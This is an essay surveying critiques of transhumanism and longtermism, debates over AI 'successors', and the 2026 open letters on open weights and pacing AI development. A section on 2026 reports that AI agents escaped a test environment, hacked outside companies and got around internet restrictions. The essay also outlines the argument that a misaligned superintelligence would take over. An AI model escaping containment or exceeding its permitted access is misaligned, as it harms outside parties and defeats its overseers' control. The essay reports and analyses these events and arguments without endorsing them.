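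The political scientist Daniel Deudney thinks settling space would endanger humanity. In *Dark Skies* (2020) he points out that a country able to deflect an asteroid from the Earth could also steer one towards it, and that colonies on other worlds might become hostile states. He wants humanity to give up large-scale settlement for the foreseeable future.

Deudney disputes the common longtermist belief that spreading into space makes extinction less likely, but his advice is consistent with Bostrom's arithmetic. If waiting 10,000 years cut existential risk by a thousandth of a percentage point, Bostrom's utilitarian would have reason to wait. The two would disagree about giving up space permanently, because Bostrom would count that loss of potential as an existential catastrophe.

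### Digital successors

The settlers might not be human. In an interview reprinted by ZNetwork, Torres says that people probably cannot colonise space without AGI, and that a superintelligence might multiply into a population that replaces humanity. In *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, Torres (2025) calls the wish for digital beings to take our place "digital eugenics". These beings could be copies of human minds or AIs unrelated to any living person. Torres doubts that copying a mind would let anyone survive, because a computer could run two copies at once and one person cannot be in two places.

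Torres distinguishes "terminal extinction", in which our species dies out, from "final extinction", in which it also leaves no successors. They argue that many people who say they oppose human extinction oppose only the final kind. Greaves and MacAskill, for example, use "human" to include any descendants with at least comparable moral status, even if they are not biological. Torres calls this a linguistic trick. The charge is unfair to philosophers who state their definition openly, but a politician who hears that a group wants to prevent human extinction would probably not guess that "human" could include non-biological descendants.

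Terminal extinction could happen because an AI killed everyone, or because parents chose small changes for their children until, after many generations, their descendants were a new species. Torres calls support for either outcome "pro-extinctionism". But if extinction is bad only because of suffering and early death, as Torres mostly believes, then extinction that is gradual and voluntary need not be bad. Torres has some sympathy with views that extinction involves some further loss, and would have to rely on one of them to object to the gradual kind.

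### Who wants humanity replaced

Torres opens the essay with Peter Thiel. In a 2025 interview for the New York Times, the columnist Ross Douthat asked Thiel whether he would prefer the human race to endure. Thiel hesitated, began several answers and said the question contained many others. When Douthat asked directly whether the human race should survive, Thiel said "Yes". WORLD's *Peter Thiel talks about the Antichrist* attributes the hesitation to Thiel's belief that an excessive fear of catastrophe could bring a tyrant to power.

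Thiel's pause is poor evidence of what he wants, and his next remarks are more useful. He said he wanted people to be able to change their hearts, minds and whole bodies, but that he would rather keep his own body than have a computer program simulate him. He wants to transform human beings radically, but Torres acknowledges that Thiel does not seem to support replacing them with separate AIs.

Others welcome the replacement of humanity. Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, argues that the moral aim of AGI should be a "worthy successor", a posthuman intelligence so capable and morally valuable that people would gladly let it govern in their place. In June 2025 he held a symposium on the idea in San Francisco and said that researchers from all the leading Western laboratories attended. The philosopher Derek Shiller has argued that once artificial creatures could have better lives than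 humans with the same resources, people should have artificial children and "engineer our extinction". His reasoning resembles Julian Savulescu's principle that parents should choose the child they expect to have the best life, but Shiller's argument concerns the whole species.

Torres also quotes Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, as saying that digital life is the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. The wording comes from the physicist Max Tegmark, who summarized in *Life 3.0* (2017) what he heard Page argue against Musk. If the summary is accurate, one of the most powerful people in the industry held this view. But Torres's claim that pro-extinctionism is "closer to the mainstream" in Silicon Valley needs more evidence. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier says he meets many AI workers who think it would be good to wipe out people, but nobody knows what share of the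 industry they represent. The people who attended Faggella's symposium did not necessarily agree with his conclusion.

Torres puts Yudkowsky in the same group because Yudkowsky has said he would ultimately sacrifice all of humanity to create superintelligences that cared about each other and had fun, if that were the only way to create them and it worked reliably. The remark shows that he does not value our species' survival above everything else. But he believes no one today knows how to build such beings reliably, and he wants governments to stop companies from trying.

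Many AI safety researchers fear a successor that kills everyone and replaces them with nothing of value. Bostrom has warned that a civilisation of brilliant machines might contain no conscious beings, and called it a "Disneyland without children". Faggella also wants to avoid an unworthy successor, but he thinks the purpose of safety is to make the handover go well. Someone who wants *Homo sapiens* to survive could support Yudkowsky's treaty today but oppose him later, if engineers found a reliable way to build the successors he described.

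## The Transhumanist Declaration and its feminist, decolonial and disability critics

In 1998 Nick Bostrom, Max More and twenty others wrote the Transhumanist Declaration, a short public statement of what their movement wanted. Scholars of gender, race and disability have criticised transhumanism for decades, mostly without mentioning AI safety. Readers can check their arguments against the Declaration to see whether transhumanists profess the view under attack. Sometimes they do, but many critics object to an image that transhumanists rely on or to something they leave out.

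### The eight clauses

The current version of Humanity+'s *The Transhumanist Declaration* dates from 2009. Its first two clauses express the hope that technology can overcome ageing, "cognitive shortcomings", involuntary suffering and humanity's confinement to Earth. The third warns that people could lose most or all of what they value, and adds that "not all change is progress". The Declaration then calls for research into these prospects, and for heavy funding to reduce existential risks, preserve life and relieve grave suffering. The sixth clause asks policymakers to respect individual rights, show solidarity with people everywhere and consider future generations. The seventh supports the wellbeing of "all sentience", including animals and any future artificial minds. The last favours wide personal choice about enhancement, including memory aids, reproductive technologies and cryonics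 (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them).

An earlier version of the Declaration, translated in the French school handout *Déclaration transhumaniste* (2002), stated that transhumanism supports no politician, party or political programme. The 2009 text drops that sentence but still proposes no particular policy. It does not specify who should pay for an enhancement, or what governments should do if only rich people can buy it.

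### Hayles and the mind without a body

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec imagined a robot surgeon that copies a patient's brain into a computer, layer by layer, while the patient stays awake. The literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles, in *How We Became Posthuman*, published in 1999, asked why anyone found this believable. Part of her answer was the information theory of Claude Shannon, an engineer at Bell Labs. Shannon measured the average information in a message as:

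H = −Σ p<sub>i</sub> log<sub>2</sub> p<sub>i</sub>

Here p<sub>i</sub> is the probability of each possible message, and H is in bits. The result of a fair coin toss carries one bit, whether the coin is copper or silver, and whether the toss decides who buys lunch or who goes to war. Engineers designing a telephone line need to ignore such differences. Hayles objected to applying the same abstraction to consciousness:

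1. People who expect to upload their minds assume that a mind is a pattern of information, which would stay the same in any material.
2. Shannon left out material and meaning to solve an engineering problem, and did not show that a mind could do without them.
3. Information theory therefore gives no reason to think that a mind would survive the move to a computer.

This is a good argument against a careless use of Shannon, but philosophers who think uploading is possible usually rely on a different premise, that a mind depends on what the brain does and not on what it is made of. Hayles's argument does not settle whether a simulated brain would be conscious. It could be like a simulated calculator, which really does add, or like a simulated storm, which makes nobody wet. Many transhumanists hold the doctrine she criticizes, but the Declaration does not mention uploading.

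Hayles later broadened her criticism in the Metanexus essay *H-*. She accepts that some transhumanists do not rely on the idea of disembodied information, but argues that they all consider technology apart from its social context. New technology reaches people through markets, governments and families. Transhumanists mostly describe what it will do for an individual, so their forecasts are a poor guide to who will benefit. They promise to end ageing, for example, but say little about population growth or how the young would support the old.

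This criticism of an omission is partly unfair. Bostrom's *Transhumanist Values* includes economic, social and institutional design among the movement's concerns, and the Declaration's sixth clause mentions solidarity. But neither text says how a society should distribute a drug that doubles the human lifespan.

Hayles looks for the missing context in science fiction. In Nancy Kress's "Beggars in Spain", parents pay for children who never need to sleep. The children outperform everyone else, who come to resent them, and some of the sleepless then want to leave and form their own society. In a reply published by IEET, the institute James Hughes directs, Russell Blackford agrees that such stories can help people think about new technology, but he denies that they refute transhumanism. Kress's story gives readers reason to ask what would happen to the people who still sleep, but it isn't evidence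 of the answer, because a novelist decides how the story turns out.

### Haraway's cyborg and the work of care

Donna Haraway wanted feminists to use technology. In *A Cyborg Manifesto* (1985), she called cyborgs, which are part organism and part machine, the "illegitimate offspring of militarism and patriarchal capitalism", but added that such offspring are often "exceedingly unfaithful to their origins". A reader who accepts her argument can't dismiss transhumanism merely because Julian Huxley was a eugenicist.

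Her disagreement with transhumanists is about what a person is:

1. Transhumanists picture a self-contained individual who will use technology to reach a higher stage of evolution.
2. People already depend on machines, other species and one another, and nobody exists apart from these connections.
3. People should therefore ask which connections to build and who is responsible for them, not how to rise above the human condition.

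These critics object to an image of progress. In *When We Have Never Been Human, What Is to Be Done?* (Gane and Haraway, 2006), Haraway said she had stopped using the word "posthuman" because people who wanted a "transhumanist techno-enhancement" took it over too easily. The literary scholar Sonia Baelo-Allué notes that people often confuse transhumanism with critical posthumanism, whose supporters question the traditional idea of the human and don't particularly want to enhance people. A transhumanist could accept Haraway's premise that people depend on others and still want a longer life among them.

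Haraway still does not oppose technology. In Laura Flanders & Friends' *Donna Haraway on Cyborgs, “Oddkin” & Resisting the Monoculture of the Mind* (2026), she said that a manifesto written today would have to deal with the world of OpenAI and with what she calls "monocultures of the mind", the reduction of thought to a mere instrument. She also complained about the energy and land that data centres use. She has little sympathy for thinking about the future and believes that people should improve the present, which puts her much further from longtermism than from transhumanism.

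Other feminists ask who looks after the enhanced person. Everyone needs care in infancy and illness, and most people need it in old age. Women do about three-quarters of the world's unpaid care work, according to a 2018 estimate by the International Labour Organization. Transhumanists usually describe a healthy, independent adult and seldom mention the people who raised that adult or clean the house. These feminists conclude that this picture of independence hides the work that makes it possible. The philosopher Eva Kittay, whose daughter had severe cognitive disabilities, argued in *Love's Labor* (1999) that a theory of justice should therefore begin with dependence.

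This is another omission, and transhumanists have a good reply to part of it. A drug that prevented dementia would spare both parents and the daughters who give up their jobs to care for them. The reply does not apply to children, who will need years of care however long they live.

Xenofeminists share the transhumanists' willingness to alter biology. The collective Laboria Cuboniks ended its 2015 manifesto with "If nature is unjust, change nature!" Its members want hormones and reproductive technology to free people from gender roles, and they care strongly about who owns and controls these tools. Feminists therefore don't have to reject enhancement, but xenofeminists would find the Declaration's last clause insufficient, because being allowed to choose hormones does little for someone who can't get them.

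### "Man" as the measure of the human

The Jamaican theorist Sylvia Wynter gave race scholars their most widely used argument in a long essay of 2003:

1. European thinkers from the Renaissance onward replaced the Christian believer with a new ideal, rational "Man", and from the nineteenth century described him in the language of biology and economics.
2. This ideal described prosperous European men, but Europeans treated it as a description of humanity.
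3. People who did not fit it therefore seemed less than fully human, which helped to justify taking their land and labour.

Everhart (2016) applies Wynter's theory to transhumanism and posthumanism. If transhumanists take "Man" as their starting point, they will improve on one group's ideal and call the result an improvement of humanity. The Declaration's first clause shows where such a hidden standard might operate. People in every culture have wanted to escape pain and death, so those hopes do not depend on "Man". But "cognitive shortcomings" can only be judged against a standard, and the history of IQ testing shows how easily the people who set such a standard can choose one that suits them.

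Cave and Dihal (2020), in *The Whiteness of AI*, examine pictures of intelligent machines. They cite an experiment in which researchers recoloured images of a humanoid robot to match white or Black skin. Between 53% and 70% of participants assigned the robot the corresponding race, though they could have answered that race did not apply. In other experiments, people playing a shooting game showed a racial bias towards robots similar to the one they showed towards humans. Cave and Dihal also ran two Google image searches and listed well-known films, and found that humanoid AI was overwhelmingly white. Their main argument is:

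1. Western culture mostly portrays intelligent machines as white.
2. Habit alone does not explain this, since white writers have often modelled aliens on other races, such as the East Asian villain in *Flash Gordon*.
3. Western culture has long associated intelligence, professional work and power with white people.
4. The portrayals therefore probably reflect that association.

Cave and Dihal add that a white robot servant lets white people imagine a life of leisure without the women of colour who now do much of the domestic work.

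The experiments are good evidence that people assign race to robots, but the second premise needs more support. Cave and Dihal name several non-white aliens without counting how common they are, and some aliens, such as Superman, are white. Hollywood gave most leading roles of every kind to white actors, which could explain why the Terminator is white without any theory of intelligence. Counting the white and non-white robots and aliens in films of the same period would help decide between the explanations. Park (2021) replied in *More than Skin Deep* that film-makers present whiteness in many ways, and that scholars should study it together with gender.

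Quillette's *The White of the AI* (2021) rejects the whole approach, arguing that AI is essentially the automation of mathematics and logic. This misses the point, because Cave and Dihal are writing about pictures, and an illustrator has to choose a colour for the robot even though an algorithm has no skin.

### Ali on transhumanism and whiteness

Syed Mustafa Ali, a lecturer in computing at the Open University, makes a stronger claim in *Transhumanism and/as Whiteness* (2017). It relies on the idea of a "White Crisis", a feeling among white people that others threaten their dominance:

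1. When people have challenged white supremacy, its defenders have restated it in new terms, first religious, then philosophical, scientific and cultural.
2. Non-white people now contest the idea that only Europeans are fully human.
3. Transhumanists draw a new line, with transhumans above it and ordinary humans below.
4. Transhumanism therefore preserves the old hierarchy in a technological form.

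He thinks that feminists who saw the cyborg as a liberating figure were somewhat naive, because the same hierarchy can absorb it.

Ali's evidence in *Muslim, Not Supermuslim* (2024) includes a 2013 survey in which 85.4% of transhumanists described themselves as white and 1% as Black. He treats Indian transhumanists as an exception that confirms his theory, which makes the theory hard to test, since any non-white supporter can count as someone the movement has assimilated. To show that transhumanism exists because it preserves white dominance, he would need evidence that a fear of losing that dominance attracted people to it. None of the Declaration's clauses expresses such a fear, and the sixth contradicts it, though a theory about hidden motives allows for that.

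A weaker version of the argument, which does not assume a hidden motive, is that high prices for enhancements could widen existing racial inequalities, as with embryo screening. Bostrom has said that transhumanists want wide access to the technology. Ali answers that wide access is not necessarily equal, and that nobody has asked whether everyone wants the technology.

Hughes tried to solve the problem of access in *Citizen Cyborg* (2004), which set out "democratic transhumanism". He argued that people have a right to control their own bodies, but that without public support only the rich could exercise it. He therefore wanted the state to make sure that enhancements are safe and provide them to everyone, as many countries do with medicine. This proposal fills the largest gap in the Declaration, although it commits only the transhumanists who agree with Hughes. It does not answer Ali's second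 point, because people who do not want to change can still come under pressure to do so when enhancements are free, especially if employers begin to prefer those who have them.

### Futures without disability

Biopolitical Philosophy's *Transhumanism is Eugenics for Educated White Liberals* (2023) argues that ableism, white supremacy and patriarchy cannot be understood separately. Disability scholars have also made several arguments that do not depend on that claim.

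The oldest disability argument is the social model, which British activists developed in the 1970s. They distinguished impairment, such as being unable to walk, from disability, the disadvantage society adds to it. For example, a wheelchair user can't enter a building because the architect put in steps. If much of the disadvantage comes from buildings, employers and attitudes, improving bodies alone doesn't address much of the cause. The Declaration has this gap, since it doesn't mention access. But disabled critics of the model have pointed out that a ramp does not relieve chronic pain or exhaustion. Some people will therefore want physical improvements as well as better access.

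The expressivist objection concerns the reproductive choices mentioned in the last clause, including embryo selection:

1. Parents who reject an embryo because it would become a disabled child let one trait stand for the whole person.
2. When many parents do this with official approval, they send the message that such people should not exist.
3. The practice therefore wrongs disabled people, even if no parent intends an insult.

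The usual reply is that parents have many motives. A couple who think no less of disabled people may still doubt that they can afford the care. Women also take folic acid to prevent spina bifida, and hardly anyone thinks this insults people who have it. The philosopher Adrienne Asch, who was blind, distinguished preventing a condition in a future child from rejecting a particular embryo or fetus because of it. The objection does apply to a stated doctrine like transhumanism, but only to the part about choosing who will be born, which doesn't include an adult taking a memory drug.

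In *The Bioethics of Enhancement* (2016), Melinda Hall argues that transhumanists promise freedom from the body's limits and treat disability as the clearest example of those limits. Their case for enhancement then appeals largely because it assumes that nobody would want to be disabled. In *Feminist, Queer, Crip* (2013), Alison Kafer similarly argues that if people see disability only as a tragedy, they will think a good future is one without disabled people and will have little reason to ask what disabled people want from it. Kafer also criticises followers of Haraway for treating disabled people as ready-made cyborgs without asking how they pay for their equipment. Both Hall and Kafer criticise an image of the good life that many transhumanists assume, though the Declaration does not state it.

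Many disabled people do want enhancement. The engineer Hugh Herr lost both legs below the knee after a climbing accident in 1982, and made artificial feet that let him climb routes he could not manage before. Transhumanists can support both Herr and someone who refuses a cure, because they defend "morphological freedom", a person's right to change their own body or leave it as it is. Anders Sandberg, who helped write the Declaration, has argued that this right protects disabled people from pressure to become normal.

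Some transhumanists have not kept to that principle. In 2004 doctors in Seattle gave a six-year-old girl with profound disabilities hormones to keep her small, and removed her uterus and breast buds. Her parents said a smaller body would make her more comfortable and easier to move. George Dvorsky, a director of Hughes's institute, defended the treatment, arguing that she lacked the cognitive capacity to feel any indignity. Morphological freedom gave her little protection because she could not choose. The Declaration's seventh clause offers more because it covers anyone who can feel, regardless of cognitive ability.

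Torres once called for people to slow or completely halt technological innovation, and elsewhere for an end to attempts to control nature. Brennan replies that disabled people who need ventilators would die, as would premature babies in intensive care. Brennan also takes a daily pill, costing pennies, for a disease that would otherwise make life unlivable. This is a strong reply to Torres's words, though Brennan allows that Torres may have meant something milder. It does not answer Hall or Kafer, who do not want to take away anyone's ventilator. Kafer wants the future to have room for disabled people, and a ventilator lets a disabled person go on living as a disabled person.

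### What the critiques reach in AI safety

Most AI safety researchers are trying to control machines, not to enhance people. They can endorse the Declaration's call to reduce existential risks and ignore its last clause. Hayles's argument about uploading therefore bears on Bostrom's estimates of how many digital people could exist, but not on whether an AI system might escape human control. In Right Click Save's *When We Became Posthuman* (2025), she says that something can process information and act on it without being conscious. If so, a machine that isn't conscious could still be dangerous.

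In 2019 Ali extended his theory to existential risk and connected the fear of AI with the "White Crisis". As an attempt to debunk that fear, this has the same problem as the argument about eugenics. Andrew Yao, a leading Chinese computer scientist, has signed warnings about losing control of AI, and anxiety about white dominance is unlikely to explain his concern. Cave and Dihal argue more modestly that the imagery could focus debate on the risks to white middle-class men. Extinction would kill everyone, but their point may still apply to which lesser harms researchers choose to study.

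The decolonial argument that applies most directly has little to do with transhumanism. In "Decolonial AI" (2020), Shakir Mohamed, Marie-Therese Png and William Isaac write that colonial powers took labour and resources from people who had no say. They see a similar pattern when AI companies hire poorly paid workers abroad to label data, or test systems in countries with weak legal protection, while a few rich countries write the rules. They conclude that developers should give the people affected a share in the decisions. Safety work can follow this pattern too. People have to read violent text to train a filter that blocks it, and the Kenyan contractors Gebru described did that work for ChatGPT.

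Wynter's question arises when researchers speak of aligning AI with "human values", because someone has to decide whose values those are. In 2023 Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans to help write principles for a chatbot. This group was broader than Anthropic's own staff, but it excluded people outside the United States, who make up more than 95% of the world's population.

Disability scholars have the most to say about AI safety proposals that go beyond controlling AI. Most objections to human enhancement also apply to Yudkowsky and Soares's suggestion that enhanced humans might solve the alignment problem. They apply as well to hopes that a friendly superintelligence will cure every disease, since its designers would have to decide what counts as a disease. Many Deaf people regard themselves as a community with its own languages, and a system that classified deafness as a disease could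 end that community by offering every hearing parent of a deaf baby a free and painless cure.

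## Accelerationists and AI pessimists as two sides of one ideology

Torres and other critics argue that people who want to build AI as fast as possible and people who think it will kill everyone belong to one movement, though they seem to have little in common. Two open letters from the AI industry, published four days apart in July 2026, are one way to test this claim.

### The letters of July 2026

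On 24 July, 25 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz, published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). A model's weights are the billions of numbers it learns in training, and anyone who downloads them can run and alter the model on their own computers. The signatories asked American policymakers to give startups and researchers more computing power, invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They also defended distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. According to Fortune (2026), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared the letter to argue against a possible ban. By 3 August more than 270 organisations had signed, and Microsoft's longer list includes OpenAI, Google and Amazon.

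On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that their companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then advance faster than anyone's ability to control it. Because competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that they did not ask for a pause.

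More than 1,300 people signed the open letter, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduces a rough early count in which 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. A launch-day copy of the list, akrolsmir (2026), *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 signatories, of whom 267 are anonymous.

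The letters do not divide the industry into two camps. OpenAI signed the first and endorsed the second. Meta was among the first 25 signatories of "Open Weights", and its chief scientist signed "Pacing the Frontier". Anthropic did not sign "Open Weights", but *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) quotes its statement that it "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models".

Many signatories also represent neither ideology well. Comcast, DoorDash and Spotify have ordinary business reasons to want models they can run cheaply. Soares complained that "Pacing the Frontier" was "softpedaling" and should have asked for the option to stop.

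### What both letters leave out

In Truthout's *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*, Tim Scott argues that the letters point towards the same future, in which AI is everywhere but ownership of the most powerful systems has not changed. Free weights would spread AI through the economy, but it would still run on chips from Nvidia and in data centres owned by Amazon, Microsoft and Google, all of which signed "Open Weights". Pacing the frontier would make a few companies indispensable to defining the dangers and writing the rules.

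Scott also distinguishes open weights from open source. The Open Source Initiative's definition requires developers to release the training code and detailed information about the data, which most open-weight developers withhold. Someone who downloads such a model can change how it behaves without learning how it was made or who labelled its data.

Scott is right that neither letter raises the question of who should own AI. But the organisers of "Pacing the Frontier" needed signatures from people at rival companies, and Mowshowitz thinks they kept the wording vague on purpose. The omission is therefore weak evidence of what each signatory believes. A company can also leave its own ownership unquestioned without any vision of posthumans, so Scott's argument supports a charge of corporate self-interest better than it supports the bundle thesis.

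### Effective accelerationism

The claim that accelerationists and AI pessimists share one ideology spread after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days. Journalists described a fight between effective altruists and accelerationists. Doctorow (2023) replied in *The real AI fight* that the two were "in vigorous agreement about something genuinely stupid". In December, Torres developed the argument in *'Effective Accelerationism' and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, published in Truthdig.

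Guillaume Verdon, writing as "Beff Jezos", had announced effective accelerationism, or e/acc, on Twitter in May 2022, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. As Torres reconstructs it, his argument runs:

1. The universe is moving towards maximum entropy, or disorder.
2. Living things speed this up by using energy, and intelligent ones speed it up more.
3. Companies, markets and a civilisation spread across galaxies would use energy faster still.
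4. People should therefore build AGI and expand into space as quickly as they can.

The first step is standard physics. The second draws on a speculative theory by the physicist Jeremy England, and Verdon added the third himself. Torres objects that a fact about what the universe does cannot establish what people ought to do.

Torres accepts that Verdon wants to maximise energy use while the longtermists want to maximise moral value. But both hope for a vast civilisation in space whose members need not be biological, and both would regard the loss of all consciousness as a disaster. Torres therefore calls their quarrel a "family dispute". As evidence, Torres quotes Rob Bensinger of MIRI, who was asked whether there was a version of e/acc for everything except things like nuclear weapons and bioweapons, and answered that the term for that was "doomer".

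Ethan Zuckerman made a milder version of the case in Prospect in January 2024. He used TESCREAL to explain a debate that might otherwise seem "esoteric, if not entirely insane", and thought both sides were sincere. The political scientist Henry Farrell compared the rift to a religious schism in *The Singularity is Nigh!*, an essay first published by The Economist.

### Andreessen and Land

Marc Andreessen published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" on 16 October 2023. Jones (2023) describes it as 5,200 words in 15 parts, with line breaks like a poem. Andreessen calls AI a "philosopher's stone" that can cure illnesses and looks forward to "an intelligence takeoff" (quoted in Fortune, 2023). He also says that the planet is "dramatically underpopulated" (quoted in Miessler, *Extracted Wisdom*).

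These hopes resemble the longtermists' vision of growth. But in his June 2023 essay "Why AI Will Save the World", Andreessen wrote that AI was no more likely to come alive than a toaster. On that view, AI is a tool for people, not their successor, which separates him from both Verdon and Yudkowsky.

Andreessen's manifesto lists the English philosopher Nick Land among its "patron saints". Land developed his version of accelerationism in the 1990s. He sees capitalism as a process that drives itself and that nobody can stop, and AI as the point where capitalism becomes aware of itself. CounterPunch quotes his best-known line, "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future." Cosmonaut's *The Future is the Past* contrasts him with early twentieth-century futurists, who trusted human reason to overcome both capitalism and the limits of biology.

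Land therefore agrees with Yudkowsky that superintelligence would end humanity, but he doesn't try to prevent it. Yudkowsky's early view was closer to Land's. Arc quotes Yudkowsky on what the Singularity might do to humans: "If it comes down to Us or Them, I'm with Them."

### The pessimists' argument

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue, in outline:

1. Engineers do not write an advanced AI's goals. They adjust billions of numbers until the system performs well in training.
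2. Many different goals could produce the same performance, so the system will probably end up with goals nobody intended.
3. A superintelligence would pursue those goals using resources that people need to live, and people could not stop it.
4. If anyone builds one with methods like today's, everyone will die.

None of the steps in the argument depends on believing that posthumans would be a good thing or that the far future matters most. A critic could still object that training produces good enough goals, or that people would notice the problem in time.

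The table compares the positions on the main points in dispute.

| | Andreessen | Verdon | Land | Yudkowsky and Soares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is superintelligence coming? | Expects an "intelligence takeoff" | Yes, and people should hurry | Yes, inevitably | Possibly soon, unless governments stop it |
| Is a posthuman future desirable? | Wants AI to make people more capable | Yes, biology is optional | Does not try to save humanity | Yes in the long run, if it is safe |
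| How likely is catastrophe? | Very unlikely | "Zero or near zero" | Humanity ends | Almost certain with present methods |
| What should governments do? | Not slow AI down | Leave it to the market | They cannot stop it | Ban it worldwide |

The agreement is strongest in the first row and absent from the last. Torres pictures a map of ideologies on which accelerationists and effective altruists stand an inch apart, with AI ethics three feet away. This is a fair picture of their hopes for the distant future, but on policy Torres is close to Yudkowsky. In *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* (Truthdig, September 2026), Torres writes that a sane society "would immediately shut down these companies".

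### Where no policy can satisfy both

As a compromise, governments could regulate only the largest training runs and leave smaller open models alone. This would satisfy many of the companies that signed "Open Weights" and many of the employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier".

A pause that binds only the closed companies works only while open models lag behind. If open models trail by eight months and governments halt the closed companies for two years, open developers who keep up their pace will catch up after eight months and be ahead for the next sixteen. A long pause therefore has to bind open developers too, and nobody can recall weights that people have already copied. Distillation makes the problem harder because it helps followers catch up. "Open Weights" defends the practice in general, while Amodei wants a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation.

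Committed accelerationists and pessimists cannot compromise even on how to protect people from a dangerous AGI. Torres reports that accelerationists want a thousand good AGIs to protect people from a bad one. Yudkowsky and Soares think the first superintelligence could kill everyone, and they want governments to agree on a halt. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes such an agreement in detail.

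### Who slowed down in 2026

On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into outside companies. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its training and that the industry "may have to pace the rate of AI development". OpenAI's own account, "Path to Astra", describes a two-week pause in part of its training and a delay to its largest planned run, which it restarted on 28 August. In an August post, "Improving our alignment and security efforts", Anthropic announced that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

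In "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September, Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking global cooperation. Anthropic committed to hosting evaluators. The news agency ANI reported that Altman promised to do the same and that Elon Musk posted "Dario is right". Later that month, according to the Press Trust of India, OpenAI announced a much broader pause for its most capable models after an agent got around internet restrictions.

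ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg implied the industry did not need to slow down, though he said Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns. President Trump said more bluntly that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News, and the Associated Press reported that he vowed never to "stifle" AI.

The TESCREAL label does not predict this division well. Torres places Altman, Amodei and Musk in the movement, and all three supported some form of slowing down. Trump, who refused to slow down, is not generally considered a transhumanist. The breach seems to have changed Altman's position more than ideology did.

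Torres could reply that none of these men has given up on superintelligence. The summer's pauses lasted only weeks, and Amodei wants to pace development, not end it. Semafor reported that in February Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. Torres also points out that Amodei has written hopefully about mind-uploading and that Altman signed up to have his brain preserved. This is good evidence of what they hope for, though revenue would also explain why they keep building.

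Torres is less careful in describing what AI pessimists fear, and writes that Amodei sees a 25% chance that his technology "might kill everyone". Amodei gave that figure in 2025 for things going "really, really badly", which could include disasters that most people survive.

### Fear of AI outside the movements

Many people who fear advanced AI do not want a posthuman future. The Progressive's *We Must Rise To Meet the AI Threat* (2026), by a group of long-time social-justice activists, calls for a moratorium on new computing capacity for training the largest models until there are enforceable standards for safety, transparency and environmental protection. In Common Dreams' *The AI Emergency Is Already Here*, a long-time anti-war campaigner writes that he understood the danger of extinction only in the abstract until he read about AI agents that had escaped. New York State Assembly's *A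 Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), by the sponsors of three state AI laws, calls the same kind of behaviour a "warning shot".

This concern extends beyond the left. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, which gathered over 50,000 signatures, according to the Center for AI Safety. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist and a fierce opponent of transhumanism, signed it.

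Some of these people may have first met the idea of dangerous superintelligence through Bostrom or Yudkowsky. But they don't share the hopes that are supposed to unite the two camps, and several give recent incidents as their reason. Slow Boring objects to the labels, since nobody calls people who want to regulate power companies "electricity doomers", and few people who raise safety concerns say humanity is doomed.

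### What the quarrel crowds out

Critics can concede all this and still argue that the quarrel takes attention from other questions. Maréchal complains that policymakers take for granted that AI will transform everything and that people can only adapt. O'Sullivan argues in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* that talk of an inevitable superintelligence presents its builders as the only people who can keep everyone safe. Higdon (2026) argues in *AI Techno-Utopianism and Doomsday Threats Distract From Big Tech's Current Harms* that utopian promises and doomsday warnings both distract from what Big Tech companies are doing now. In *The Plausible Techno-Dystopian Future*, Grossman (2026) thinks the harms are multiplying but that none involves "a digital demon that kills us all".

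In 2025, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this claim in survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants who read about existential risks from AI became more worried about them, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. The experiments measured what individuals felt soon after reading a headline, so they can't show whether legislators or funders neglect one problem when they take up another.

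Some campaigners combine concerns about AI's present harms with concerns about its safety. At a symposium in April 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders discussed job losses, loneliness among young people and mass surveillance before warning that humanity could lose control of AI, according to Common Dreams. The activists in The Progressive likewise want a single moratorium to address both safety and environmental concerns. Their demand goes further than "Pacing the Frontier", whose signatories asked for a way to control the speed of AI development but did not address whether the public should be able to refuse it.

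## Surveillance, treaties and the charge of authoritarianism

Halting a dangerous technology requires finding the people working on it and being able to stop them. Nick Bostrom has imagined a world that does this by making everyone wear a camera. Eliezer Yudkowsky and researchers at his institute, MIRI, want a treaty to stop the development of the most advanced AI. Critics on the left and the right call such ideas authoritarian.

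### The urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. He asks what would have happened if physicists in the 1930s had discovered that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Governments could have closed every physics department, but someone would have leaked or rediscovered the secret.

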